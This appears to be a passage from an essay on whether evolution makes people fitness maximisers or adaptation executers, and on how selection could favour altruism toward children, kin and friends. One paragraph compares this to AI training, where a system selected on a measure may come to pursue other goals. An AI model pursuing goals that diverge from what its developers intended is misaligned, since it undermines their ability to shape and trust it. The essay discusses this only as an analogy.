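The example gives the inherited preference an advantage by assuming that A is always the better option. Suppose instead that A is better in only some of the places where these animals live, and the odds are reversed elsewhere. The animal that judges by offspring still finds the better option two times in three everywhere, so it averages 14/9. The animal born preferring A averages 15/9 where A is better but only 12/9 where B is better. The two types do equally well if A is better in two thirds of places. If A is better in fewer places than that, selection favours the animal that judges by offspring.

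More evidence would also help the experimenter, which would choose correctly about 94% of the time if it could observe ten results from each option. But if it had to produce those results itself, it would have had about thirty offspring by then. Humans can partly avoid this problem by watching how their neighbours' families turn out, which the example leaves out. They can also learn how reproduction works, and so predict the effect of a choice without trying it.

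A direct desire for offspring should therefore do better in a creature that understands reproduction well and lives in conditions unlike those of its ancestors. People today arguably fit that description, but their inherited desires are much older than both the knowledge and the conditions.

### Contraception and small families

If people wanted above all to spread their genes, it would be hard to explain why they welcome contraception. People can enjoy sex without checking whether it could produce a child, and Yudkowsky observes that they have no instinctive revulsion towards condoms. But contraception alone is weak evidence, because a couple could use it to space births and still raise as many children as possible.

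Most men never try to donate sperm, even though donation could give them genetic children whom others would raise, with little effort or expense on their part. A man who cared above all about spreading his genes should be eager to donate as often as clinics let him. Embarrassment or worry about later contact may put some men off, but a strong desire to spread their genes would outweigh such concerns.

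The number of children people choose to have is stronger evidence that they do not simply want to reproduce. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reports that over the past two centuries, people in societies with very different religions and economies have come to limit their families to around two children or fewer. By 2012 more than half the world's population lived where birth rates were below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to replace the parents' generation. Symons emphasises that people limit their families knowingly. They can see that some couples of ordinary means have very large families, but few want to copy them.

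A defender of fitness maximising can reply that parents with only two children can give each of them more education and money, and that these advantages might eventually lead to more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea on 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants up to 2009. The parents of the cohort had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort members had 1.7.

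The data supported the first half of the idea. Cohort members from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, after adjustment for the parents' social position and other differences at birth. They were also less likely to go to university, and their families later had lower incomes. The benefit of a small family was greatest when the parents were well off. It extended to the cohort's children and grandchildren but shrank with each generation. Parental family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort members, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

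Small families did not bring greater long-term reproductive success. Beyond the cohort's own generation, their descendants were no more likely to survive childhood or marry, and did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated long-term fitness by calculating how many further children each living descendant would have at 2009 birth and death rates, then adding up these numbers, weighted by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member. This total rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, even among people with the largest families. It would have levelled off or fallen if moderate families were best in the long run. The correlation between number of children and estimated long-term fitness was 0.84.

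The cohort came from one part of a country with a generous welfare state, and the estimate assumes that 2009 rates will continue. A future disaster that only rich families survived could still change the result. But Colleran, who reviewed the wider research four years later, also found no evidence that low-fertility families eventually turn their advantages into more descendants. Models in which small families leave more descendants in the long run have needed very special conditions.

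These findings show that people in rich countries do not maximise their fitness, but they do not show which desires people act on instead. Goodman and colleagues discuss a proposal by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because people who had them once tended to have more surviving children. Where schooling is expensive and almost every child survives, the same striving leads parents to have fewer children. Cultural evolutionists put more weight on imitation. People tend to copy prestigious people, and in modern economies many prestigious people delayed having children to reach their position. Both accounts are compatible with adaptation execution, since a tendency to copy successful people may itself be an adaptation.

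Parents may stop at two children because they want an easier life or because they want to give each child more attention, so small families do not show that people are selfish either. Many people do want children, often for the children's own sake, but they usually want to bring up one or two and see them do well. This is different from wanting as many copies of one's genes as possible, which gives no reason to stop at two or to adopt.

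### Where behaviour does track reproduction

Human behavioural ecologists study how people's behaviour affects their reproduction in particular environments. Their models resemble those of economists, with people maximising fitness subject to limits on time, food and money. The models do not usually specify how people arrive at their decisions. This approach has had considerable success in small-scale and pre-industrial societies.

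Across a range of such societies, for example, men with more wealth or status have had more children. There is also some evidence that people in traditional societies have had close to the number of children that maximises their later descendants, given that more children means less for each. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, reported evidence of this trade-off in church records covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A woman in those conditions who had fewer children than she could have might not have lost any fitness. Even in the Swedish study, cohort members from better-off families had more children than those from poorer ones, mainly because poorer men more often had none. This advantage did not last into the next generation.

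Two other cases became part of a dispute with evolutionary psychologists. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. The same year, John and Stamati Crook argued that polyandry, in which one woman marries several husbands, helped some Tibetans reproduce under certain conditions. Their work treated people as trying, "consciously or unconsciously", to optimise their reproductive success.

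Symons did not dispute the correlations, but he objected that they are very little evidence of what people want. Yanomamö men might pursue revenge, respect or whatever their neighbours admire, and any of these could produce the same correlations. The landlords, monasteries and taxes that made polyandry worthwhile in Tibet are also too recent for selection to have produced a mechanism for dealing with them. He compared such studies to counting the children of people who do and do not step out of the way of trucks. Those who step aside probably have more children, but nobody could learn from the count how eyes and muscles work.

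The objection is serious, but it applies to both sides. If we cannot tell what Yanomamö men want by counting their children, the same is true of Swedes in Uppsala. Low fertility is evidence only against the hypothesis that people pursue reproduction and are good at it. To learn their actual motives, we need other evidence, such as the reasons they give or what they do when they must choose between reproduction and another goal.

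Behavioural ecologists have also been less committed to the idea that people maximise fitness than their critics sometimes suggest. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, they have generally assumed that people in industrial societies are unlikely to do so, which may be partly why they studied those societies less. Their findings do show that people adjust their behaviour to local conditions in ways that often favour reproduction. The mechanisms people inherit must therefore be flexible, which a crude picture of adaptation execution leaves out.

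### Two descriptions of one system

Some critics think the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness is false. A chess computer only executes instructions, they say, but it is also trying to win. In the same way, an organism might maximise its fitness by executing its adaptations. This resembles Mayr's point that evolutionary and proximate explanations do not compete.

The comparison with a chess program fails because people and chess programs work differently inside. A chess program scores positions by how good they are for winning and picks its moves by that score. Nobody has found anything in the human brain that scores acts by their expected number of descendants. A creature that did score acts this way would also behave differently from people when conditions changed. It would lose its taste for sweets on learning that they were harming its chances of reproduction,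 whereas many people go on liking sweets after learning that sweets are bad for them.

The critics can fall back on the claim that people maximise what would have been their expected fitness in ancestral conditions. Tooby and Cosmides say something close to this, so little disagreement would remain. But this is no longer a claim about people's goals, because how a desire evolved does not determine what the person wants.

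Writers on AI safety argue over how far humans depart from fitness because training an AI system, like evolution, selects for whatever scores well on some measure, and the system may end up pursuing something else. Yudkowsky holds that in humans the single aim "was not faithfully transmitted", but splintered into a thousand desires. Readers cited his essay in comments on a post with a more favourable title, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Both positions can be right, since people may reliably pursue status and have few children as a result. How far humans depart from fitness also depends on how fitness is measured. Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are so many more of them than before. But people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could.

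### Whether later generations will want descendants

The economist Robin Hanson's *On Evolved Values* describes present human values as a "big mess of opaque habits and desires" that roughly served reproduction in the conditions where they evolved. Selection has not stopped, however, and Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He argues that a simple, abstract goal is a better guide than a collection of old habits when conditions are varied and keep changing. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which the animal that judges by results does better once the past becomes an unreliable guide.

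Hanson thinks social institutions would change which behaviours lead to more descendants, but selection would still favour those behaviours. If a government decided who could have children, selection would favour people who gained influence over it and used that influence to have more descendants. If crowds punished anyone who broke their norms, selection would favour people who pleased the crowds. He accepts that someone today may not care about having more descendants, and may prefer to build a bridge or invent something useful. But such acts will become rarer if they reduce the number of people who inherit or learn the tendency to perform them. The only way he sees to prevent this is for a powerful world government to halt evolution or slow it drastically, which he fears would lead to decay.

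Hanson's prediction holds only if people differ in how much they value descendants, pass that difference on through genes or culture, and selection keeps pace with other changes. Colleran describes models in which new ways of life that reduce family size appear faster than selection can remove people's susceptibility to them. Selection might also raise birth rates more directly, for example by strengthening the desire to hold a baby or weakening the desire for a career. People with those desires could have large families without thinking about their descendants in the abstract, and they would be adaptation executers just as their ancestors were. Hanson allows that there may be several stable outcomes, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, although he doubts that those would last.

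## How selection could favour caring about others for their own sake

Concern for other people could have spread as the taste for sugar did, because it helped those who had it to reproduce. Human children need years of feeding and protection, so people who neglected theirs would have had few grandchildren, and selection favoured whatever made parents look after their children. Those parents might have had their children's welfare as a terminal goal, or they might only have wanted to end the distress they felt when a child suffered.

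Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that natural selection is unlikely to have given people only self-directed goals. They called their case provisional and based it on parental care. This let them avoid the dispute over whether biological altruism can evolve, since looking after one's own child usually increases one's own reproductive success. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Stich described the psychological processes in more detail than they had and concluded that their argument fails.

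### Three parents

Suppose a child wakes in the night with a fever. An altruistic parent has the child's welfare as a terminal goal. She notices the fever, works out that the child needs water and medicine, and gets up to fetch them.

A hedonistic parent has only two terminal goals, to feel pleasure and to avoid pain, and she wants to help her child only as a means to them. Stich describes two ways she might come to want this. She may notice that she feels bad because her child is ill, and believe that helping will end the feeling. Or she may feel nothing yet but believe that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. Sober and Wilson concentrated on the first case, though they thought their argument would work equally well against the second. They argued against hedonism because they considered it the hardest version of egoism to refute.

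A pluralist parent wants her child to be well for the child's own sake, and also wants her own distress to end. If such parents exist, psychological altruism is true.

All three parents get out of bed, and the child is equally well off with any of them. Selection can favour one of them only if they differ in something that affects reproduction. Sober and Wilson considered three possible differences. The first was availability, or whether some members of the population already have the mechanism, since selection can't spread it otherwise. The second was reliability, or how dependably the mechanism produces help when a child needs it. The third was energetic efficiency, or how much energy the mechanism takes to build and run.

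Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that an altruistic mechanism would have been less available than a hedonistic one, or would have used more energy. This seems fair, because in Stich's more detailed version both the altruistic and the hedonistic parent must recognise that the child is ill, want to do what will help it most, and work out what that is. The hedonistic parent differs only in having a further goal and a further belief, from which her desire to help follows. Sober and Wilson therefore rested their case on reliability.

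### Why an altruistic parent might be more reliable

In the altruistic parent, the belief that the child is ill leads directly to a desire to help. In the hedonistic parent, the belief must first cause distress, which then causes the desire to help. Sober and Wilson thought it very unlikely that the belief would cause distress every time, and the altruistic parent would want to help even when it didn't.

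Invented figures can illustrate how much an extra step could matter. If each causal link works 95% of the time, the altruistic parent, who has one link, forms the desire to help in 95% of cases. The hedonistic parent, who has two, forms it in about 90% (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). Out of a thousand occasions when the child needs help, the altruistic parent fails to form the desire on 50 and the hedonistic parent on about 98.

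The pluralist parent does best. She fails to help only when both of her routes fail. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.5%. Sober and Wilson compared this arrangement to the backup systems on a space shuttle.

These results depend on the assumption that every link is equally reliable. If both of the hedonistic parent's links worked 99% of the time, she would help in 98% of cases and would be more reliable than an altruistic parent whose single link worked 95% of the time. This is plausible, because pain is a powerful motive. The pluralist's figure also depends on the two routes being independent. They are not entirely independent, because both require her to notice that the child is ill, so both fail if she sleeps through the crying.

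Sober and Wilson also argued that the hedonistic parent must feel the right amount of distress or pleasure. Her child's recovery has to please her more than chocolate ice cream or a massage would, or she will choose those instead. They wrote that setting these amounts correctly "may require some tricky engineering".

Sober and Wilson's remaining argument was that the hedonistic parent helps because she believes helping will make her feel better, and experience can contradict this belief. Some babies cry for hours whatever anyone does. A parent who got up night after night only for relief, and never felt any, might conclude that getting up was pointless. Sober and Wilson observed that instrumental desires tend to fade when acting on them doesn't bring what the person expected. The hedonistic parent would keep her desire to help only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". An altruistic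 parent would conclude that her remedies weren't working and look for another.

### Stich's objections

Stich rejected all of these arguments except the one about learning. Against the first, he pointed out that many other important behaviours depend on feelings that beliefs trigger. A person who believes she is in danger feels afraid, and the fear makes her protect herself. Selection could instead have given her a terminal desire to protect herself whenever she believed she was in danger. It relied on fear, even though the belief sometimes fails to trigger it. Anger and disgust work in a similar way. Sober and Wilson would have to explain why selection would have avoided such a link in parental care, and Stich found no explanation in their book.

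Stich answered the point about engineering in the same way. The sight of a tiger on the path has to produce much more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. The right balance must have been difficult to evolve, but it did evolve. Stich also credited the philosopher Edouard Machery with observing that altruists face a version of the same problem. An altruistic parent has terminal goals besides her child's welfare, so something must ensure that her desire to help is usually stronger than her desire to sleep.

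Stich agreed that a backup system makes a mechanism more reliable, but noted that redundancy almost always has a drawback. People have only one heart and one liver, and a small stroke can disable them for life. To continue with the invented figures, suppose that every child faces one emergency and dies if its parent fails to help. A purely altruistic parent saves 95% of her children and a pluralist 99.5%. The pluralist will have more surviving children only if running the second mechanism reduces the number she bears by less than about 4.5%. Nobody knows how large the reduction really is, and Sober and Wilson did not try to estimate it. Without some estimate, the argument gives no reason to expect pluralist parents rather than hedonistic or purely altruistic ones.

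Stich thought the argument about learning was original and powerful, although he corrected one detail. A hedonistic parent who gets no relief need not stop believing that helping brings relief. She might decide, as an altruistic parent would, that she chose the wrong remedy. But her belief that helping brings relief is still an ordinary belief about cause and effect, so it could be undermined by bad luck or by a theory she picked up from someone else, true or false.

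Losing this belief would do far more harm than an occasional failure to feel distress. A hedonistic parent who feels no distress on one night in twenty still cares for her child on the other nineteen, but if she stops believing that helping will make her feel better, she has no reason to help. Stich notes that she would then care for her child only by accident. If such parents each had a 3% chance of losing the belief every year (another invented figure), about a quarter would stop caring for their children within ten years. Selection should therefore favour a terminal desire to help, which does not depend on any belief about the parent's own feelings.

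### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

Stich nevertheless thought that an egoist could answer the argument. The argument assumes that the hedonistic parent's view of what will relieve her distress is an ordinary belief, which she can revise in light of almost anything else she believes. But some belief-like states are hard to change by reasoning, and people usually cannot discover them by introspection. Stich had earlier called these states "sub-doxastic".

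The rules of grammar are his best-known example. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers represent these rules in their minds and use them in every sentence. Yet a speaker can believe a completely mistaken theory of grammar and still talk as before, because the theory doesn't affect the rules she uses to speak. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke proposed that young children similarly have innate "core beliefs" about physical objects and numbers. Many people later learn theories that contradict these beliefs, but on Carey and Spelke's account they remain and still affect how people perform in experiments.

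Suppose that "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" is a fixed state of this sort. The hedonistic parent could sit up with a crying baby for a month, get no relief, and still have the representation that makes her want to help. Her desire to help would be as stable as the altruistic parent's, even though her only terminal goals were pleasure and freedom from pain, so selection could not favour the altruistic parent for being more reliable. Sober and Wilson said that such a fixed representation might be an illusion. Stich replied that some illusions help organisms to reproduce, and that selection seems to have protected useful representations from revision in other areas. He concluded that selection could have produced either kind of parent, but did not claim that parents are egoists.

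The reply works better for one of Stich's two hedonistic parents than for the other. One expects to feel bad unless she helps, and as long as that expectation is fixed, she has no alternative to helping. The other is already distressed and has a fixed belief that helping will end her distress, but she may also notice that earplugs would end it. To make her as reliable as the altruistic parent, selection would also have to stop her from believing in easier remedies.

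A parent with such a fixed state is also hard to classify, because a goal is instrumental only if it depends on a belief about means and ends. If the fixed state counts as a belief, her desire to help is instrumental and she is an egoist. If it doesn't count, because she cannot revise it or even find it in her own mind, her desire begins to look like a terminal goal. Stich finds it more natural to call the desire instrumental, since she has it only because something in her represents helping as the way to avoid pain. That seems right if she would stop wanting to help once the state disappeared. But egoism then depends on a hidden mechanism that is unlikely to show in her conduct or in her own account of her reasons.

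### From reliability to cost

In 2011 and in several later works, the philosopher Armin Schulz defended the view that selection can favour psychological altruism. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, Schulz (2013) wrote that the debate had reached an impasse, because egoistic mechanisms can evolve to produce the same behaviour as altruistic ones. If a hedonistic parent acts exactly as an altruistic parent would, comparing their behaviour cannot show which of them selection favoured.

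Several of Sober and Wilson's premises survive Stich's criticism. He did not dispute that altruistic mechanisms were available to selection. Piccinini and Schulz add that selection has produced many automatic responses that help others, so there is no reason to rule out that it also produced desires to help in animals that act on desires. The premise about learning survives in a restricted form. It counts against a hedonistic parent with ordinary beliefs, and an egoist can avoid it only by assuming something more elaborate.

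Even the argument about the extra link still has some force. Stich's comparison with fear shows that selection can build a mechanism that works through feelings, but Sober and Wilson needed only the claim that such a mechanism is less likely when a simpler one would work. Fear also prepares the body to run or fight, which a desire for safety alone might not, and this could explain why selection kept it. We don't know whether parental distress has a similar benefit. The extra link is therefore a small reason to think selection favoured the altruistic parent, and that reason depends on how strong the links are.

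Sober and Wilson treated selfish and altruistic motives as equally efficient. Piccinini and Schulz make efficiency the main consideration, asking how much effort an animal needs to decide whether to help.

### The helper's decision problem

An animal that lives with others must often decide whether to help one of them, which Piccinini and Schulz call the helper's decision problem. An egoist has to work out whether helping will benefit her, based on relatedness, the chance of repayment and the group's customs. This is the most flexible way to decide, because she can respond to every change in her circumstances. It is also the most demanding, and she often lacks the information she needs. For example, someone who meets a hungry stranger on the road usually cannot know whether he will ever repay a meal.

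A parent with a direct desire to help does not need to make the calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a child seems to need help a hundred times in a month and that each response lowers the parent's fitness by 1 unit. In 95 of those cases the child really needs help, and giving it brings the parent a benefit of 4 units after weighting by relatedness. In the other five the child is only restless, and helping brings no benefit. A parent who wants to help responds every time, for a net gain of 95 × 4 − 100 × 1 = 280 units.

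A different parent works out each time whether helping will benefit her, and loses 0.1 units in time and attention by doing so. Even if she never makes a mistake, she gains 95 × 3 − 100 × 0.1 = 275 units, which is less than the parent who helps without calculating. Each time she wrongly stayed in bed when the child was ill, she would lose another 3 units. But calculating does better when the child is merely restless in more than ten cases out of a hundred. With thirty such cases, the direct desire brings 180 units and accurate calculation brings 200.

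An unlearned desire to help should therefore evolve where the need is easy to recognise and helping nearly always benefits the helper's genes. Piccinini and Schulz add that, for such a desire to evolve, the right way to help must also vary, because a reflex would be enough if the same movement worked every time. A sick child may need water, warmth or carrying to safety, so a parent does better with a goal and the ability to think about how to reach it. Piccinini and Schulz expect similar desires to help a mate who shares in raising the young, other close relatives, and perhaps injured members of one's group.

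In other cases the value of helping depends on local conditions that stay much the same throughout an animal's life. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats live in groups whose members cooperate but can also take more than they give. Newcomers join, others leave, and alliances form within the group. An inborn desire to help every member would let cheats prosper, but working out the advantage afresh each time would be too difficult. Piccinini and Schulz therefore expect animals to learn from rewards and punishments whom to help, and so to acquire desires to help particular companions. In a companion article, *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, they say that unlearned desires to help are adaptive when they are reliably useful from one generation to the next, and learned ones are adaptive when an animal can learn them and benefit from doing so.

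| How the animal decides | When this works best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | One fixed response is nearly always right | Cooperation in most social insects |
| Unlearned desire to help | Helping nearly always pays, but the best way to help varies | Caring for a sick child |
| Learned desire to help | Whether helping pays depends on local conditions that last | Cooperation in a group that punishes cheats |
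| Working out its own advantage | Whether helping pays varies from case to case, and the facts are known | A favour that the recipient will have to return |

The first row affects where the burden of proof lies. Sesardic remarked that many people still regard belief in genuine altruism as an "underdog theory", which assumes that egoism is the normal explanation and that altruism needs special evidence. Piccinini and Schulz reply that, from an evolutionary point of view, neither is the default. The cells of a body benefit one another to their own detriment without having any goals, and bacteria and insects made decisions automatically long before any animal had desires. When desires evolved, they replaced or supplemented responses that already led some animals to help, so selection did not have to start with selfish animals and make them kinder.

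Piccinini and Schulz also argue that learning could not have produced concern for others from nothing. Rewards can strengthen a desire to help only if the animal already has one, and Piccinini and Schulz think the most likely source of that desire is unlearned concern. This is less certain in humans. If adults make the rewards for helping obvious enough for a child to understand, the child could first want to help as a way to get praise, and rewards could then strengthen that desire. A girl who shares her toys only because her parents praise her may later want to share for her friends' sake.

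### Whether the cost argument defeats the pleasure-seeking parent

The helper's decision problem is a serious difficulty for a calculating egoist. It is less serious for Sober and Wilson's hedonistic parent, who doesn't have to estimate relatedness or the chance of repayment. Her child's fever distresses her, and she acts to end the distress. Selection has spared her the calculation by connecting her feelings to her child's condition, just as it spares the altruistic parent by giving her a desire to help. But the hedonistic parent must also notice how she feels, identify the cause and infer that helping is the remedy. If these steps take time or can go wrong, a direct desire is better, though the advantage may be very small.

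Piccinini and Schulz offer another argument that would also apply to hedonists. If an egoist's sense of her well-being follows her personal reproductive success, she will refuse to help relatives whenever helping would leave her with fewer offspring, even when Hamilton's rule favours it. They acknowledge that the argument fails if her well-being follows inclusive fitness instead, but they consider this biologically implausible, and it is not clear why. A woman who felt enough distress at her brother's injury would help him even if she lost something by it. If selection can produce a desire to help a brother, it could presumably also produce distress at his pain.

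Piccinini and Schulz's argument makes it unlikely that most of the help people give their families comes from calculated self-interest. It gives a weaker reason to think that selection would favour an altruistic parent over one who cares for her child to relieve her own distress. Piccinini and Schulz say that their argument is not conclusive.

### What selection leaves to psychology

If these arguments are sound, selection could have favoured terminal goals for the welfare of others, and in some conditions such goals would have served reproduction better than calculated self-interest. This removes one common reason for accepting egoism, the belief that evolution could not have produced any other kind of motive. The arguments do not show that people have such goals, because selection acts only on the variants that arise, and a hedonistic mechanism that appeared early and worked well enough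 could have persisted even if an altruistic one would have been slightly better.

Piccinini and Schulz observe that abortion and infanticide occur in several cultures but that people everywhere regard them as difficult decisions. They take this as a sign that nearly all humans want to help offspring in need. The observation does suggest that the desire is widespread, but it is not evidence about whether the desire is terminal, because a parent might find such a decision hard either because of what it means for the child or because of the grief she expects to feel.

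*Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Doris, Stich and colleagues revised in March 2025, treats the dispute as unresolved. It says there is no simple connection between evolutionary theory and the debate over egoism, and that the theory "leaves key questions open". The entry, which Schulz co-wrote, now includes his and Piccinini's proposal without endorsing it, and suggests that evolutionary biology may have more to contribute than first appears. Most of the entry is about psychological evidence, especially the experiments in which Daniel Batson and others tried to separate concern for a suffering person from the wish to escape one's own discomfort.

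Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett proposed in 2015 that some helping comes from habits formed by past rewards, or from inherited responses that worked for a person's ancestors, rather than from pursuing a goal. Neither side of the argument about parents considered this possibility. A father may get up and start walking to the cot before he wants anything. In that case, neither an altruistic nor a hedonistic goal would explain why he got up, though he might have goals of both kinds at other times.

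Stich (2015) later argued that even if psychological altruism exists in some or all human groups, it may have no purely evolutionary explanation. People also acquire norms from their culture, so selection on genes alone may not explain why someone brought up to care for strangers does so.

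## Kinship, friendship, norms and other sources of unselfish goals

Parents can usually tell which children are theirs and easily see when a child needs help. Concern for brothers, friends or a cause is harder to explain, because people often cannot tell whether acting on it will spread their genes. Selection could only favour caring in response to signs people can detect, such as a childhood spent in the same household or a friend's loyalty. These signs can also lead people to care about someone or something that does nothing to spread their genes.

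### Signs of kinship

Humans and other animals cannot see each other's genes. To find out what animals respond to instead, biologists have moved newborn Belding's ground squirrels between litters. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, report that squirrels reared together were equally unaggressive towards each other as adults, whether or not they were related. Sisters reared apart were also less aggressive to each other than unrelated females, probably because they recognised each other's smell.

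Researchers cannot swap human babies between families, so Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, compared people whose families already differed. They expected people to recognise siblings by two signs. An older child who sees her mother caring for a newborn has good evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child cannot have seen her mother care for an older one as a newborn, so she has to rely on how many years they live together while growing up.

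Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not discover these signs of kinship by experience alone, because she would first have to know who her relatives were. Sznycer and colleagues argue that she cannot rely on what her family tells her either. Suppose a woman has two sons by one man and a daughter by another. She is equally related to all three, so selection would favour mothers who encourage their children to value one another equally. But each son is twice as closely related to his brother as to his half-sister, so selection would favour sons who care more about their full brothers.

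To study helping, Lieberman and colleagues asked 154 students aged 16 to 21 about their 287 siblings. For each sibling, the students gave the number of favours they had done in the past month and rated their willingness to donate a kidney from 0 to 6. The researchers added the two answers. They assumed that a student had seen their mother care for a sibling if the student had lived with the sibling since its birth and was certain that they had the same mother.

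When students had not seen this care, usually because the sibling was older, they helped more the longer they had lived with the sibling. The correlation was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. When students had seen it, the correlation was close to zero, but their average helping score was higher, at 8.5 compared with 7.0. Living together took about 14 to 18 years to produce as much willingness to help as seeing the mother's care did.

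Years spent with a sibling did not predict how generous students thought they were in general, so the signs were not simply a mark of stable families that bring up kind people. In other samples, the same two signs predicted how wrong people thought sibling incest was, and years together also predicted disgust at the idea of sex with their own sibling. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the mind makes a single estimate of kinship and uses it both for helping and for avoiding incest.

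Siblings who know they are unrelated can help test whether people's goals are gene-directed. Among 22 pairs in which a student had an older step- or adoptive sibling, more years together still went with more help (a correlation of 0.38). Someone who wanted only to spread her genes would have ignored those years. But 22 pairs are very few, and the researchers go too far when they conclude that signs of kinship, such as years together, outweigh beliefs about it. Among all the younger siblings, beliefs about kinship predicted helping at 0.29 after the researchers allowed for years together, while years together predicted it at only 0.12 after allowing for beliefs. Years together were clearly the better predictor only for sexual aversion. Since people's beliefs about kinship are nearly always true, the figure for beliefs could also reflect other signs, such as facial resemblance.

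Sznycer and colleagues, including Lieberman, repeated the work on helping with about 800 people in California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica. They asked the villagers, for example, how willing they would be to serve part of a sibling's jail sentence. In five of the six samples, the number of years siblings had lived together predicted helping only among people who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.63. The Argentine result pointed the same way but was weaker and not statistically significant. One of the two Californian samples is so similar in age and size to the 2007 sample that it may consist largely of the same students. Seeing the father with the newborn made no detectable difference, although few families allowed a good test of this.

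A Hungarian team found a partly similar result with a different measure. Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, asked 196 people how warm, quarrelsome and fair their childhood relations with their siblings had been. Among siblings who had grown up apart, closer genetic relatives got on better. Among those who had lived together, relatedness made no difference to the overall quality of the relationship, though full siblings quarrelled more. Hardly any of the siblings who had lived together were step-siblings, so this second result mainly compares full siblings with half-siblings.

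Gyuris and colleagues also describe a study of a polygynous Mormon community, where a father's children by different wives grow up under pressure to treat all their siblings alike. As adults, they still felt closer to their full siblings and gave them more help. Living together does not explain this preference, but seeing their own mother care for a sibling might, because half-siblings in these families have different mothers.

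The best-known evidence from unrelated children concerns marriage. The Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that children who grow up close together are not sexually attracted to each other as adults. Unrelated children raised together on Israeli communal farms, or kibbutzim, seldom married each other. In Taiwan, some families adopted infant girls as future wives for their sons, and these marriages produced fewer children and ended more often in divorce. Critics have disputed this evidence. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study of women, found that aversion to incest rose with years spent living with a sister but not with a brother, whereas Lieberman and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for moral disapproval. Sznycer and colleagues cite more direct evidence on concern for others, a study in which people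 raised together on kibbutzim were more altruistic towards each other.

If these signs produce a terminal goal, the goal is a particular person's welfare, not the survival of shared genes. The concern extends to adopted siblings because they grow up in the same household, as biological siblings usually did in ancestral conditions. But none of these studies examined why people wanted to help.

### Favours and friends

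Friends are usually no more closely related than strangers, so kin selection does not explain why people help them. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the help. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, note that this works only if helpers can detect and stop helping those who don't return help. Such exchange also seems hard to start, because an animal that returns favours in a population where no others do helps each new partner once and gets nothing back.

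Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the first favours may have required almost no sacrifice. Suppose someone who knows the way back to camp lets a lost person follow her. She loses little, and even a small reward will encourage her to do it again. Rewards of this kind could spread without an initial group of individuals who return favours. But the animal must be able to tell which of its actions benefited another, which may be why other species rarely exchange favours.

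Trivers thought that emotions such as liking, gratitude and guilt evolved to regulate exchanges of favours. Someone who likes a friend and wants her to do well may return favours reliably without keeping track of who owes what. Selection would then have favoured helping because helpers benefited in return, but the helper's own goal could be the friend's welfare.

Friendship differs from trading favours. People who insist on repaying a favour at once usually seem not to regard the other person as a friend. Tooby and Cosmides trace this difference to a problem they call the banker's paradox. Banks prefer to lend to people who don't need money, because those who need it most are least likely to repay. Similarly, a hunter-gatherer with a broken leg badly needs food and protection but may never be able to return the help. If her companions help only when they expect repayment, they will desert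 her when she needs them most.

People might still help someone in trouble if the trouble is easy to fix. It takes little effort to hold out a branch to someone who is drowning, and she may be as useful as ever the next day. Nursing her through months of illness takes far more effort and may fail. Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection therefore favoured people who made themselves hard to replace.

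Suppose, with invented figures, that Anna provides her companions with benefits worth 10 units a year, but others could supply 9 of them if she died. Beth provides only 6 units, but others could supply just 1. Their companions would then lose 1 unit a year if Anna died and 5 if Beth died. If rescuing either of them meant giving up 3 units, the companions would recover that loss within a year by saving Beth, but would need three years by saving Anna. A person would therefore benefit from having an unusual skill, such as speaking a neighbouring people's language, and from choosing companions who lack it.

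A person who values Beth highly becomes valuable to her, because that person will help her when others won't. Beth then has a reason to keep this friend alive and well, which makes Beth even more valuable to the friend. Tooby and Cosmides think that concern between two people can grow this way from a small beginning. They expect people to enjoy finding ways to help their friends without looking for anything in return, since each person has time for only a few close friends and benefits from being a good one.

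Selection would then have favoured attachment to particular people because it secured help in a crisis. The resulting goal may be for a friend to survive and flourish, whether or not she has children. If the attachment lasts after the friend can no longer give anything back, it also motivates acts that never brought a reproductive benefit, such as an old man sitting up with his dying friend.

This account fits familiar features of friendship, but Tooby and Cosmides did not test it and knew of no experiments on the motives it predicts. It predicts, for example, that people will be jealous when someone with similar talents joins their circle, but we would also expect this jealousy if people simply compete for status.

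### A disposition that others can see

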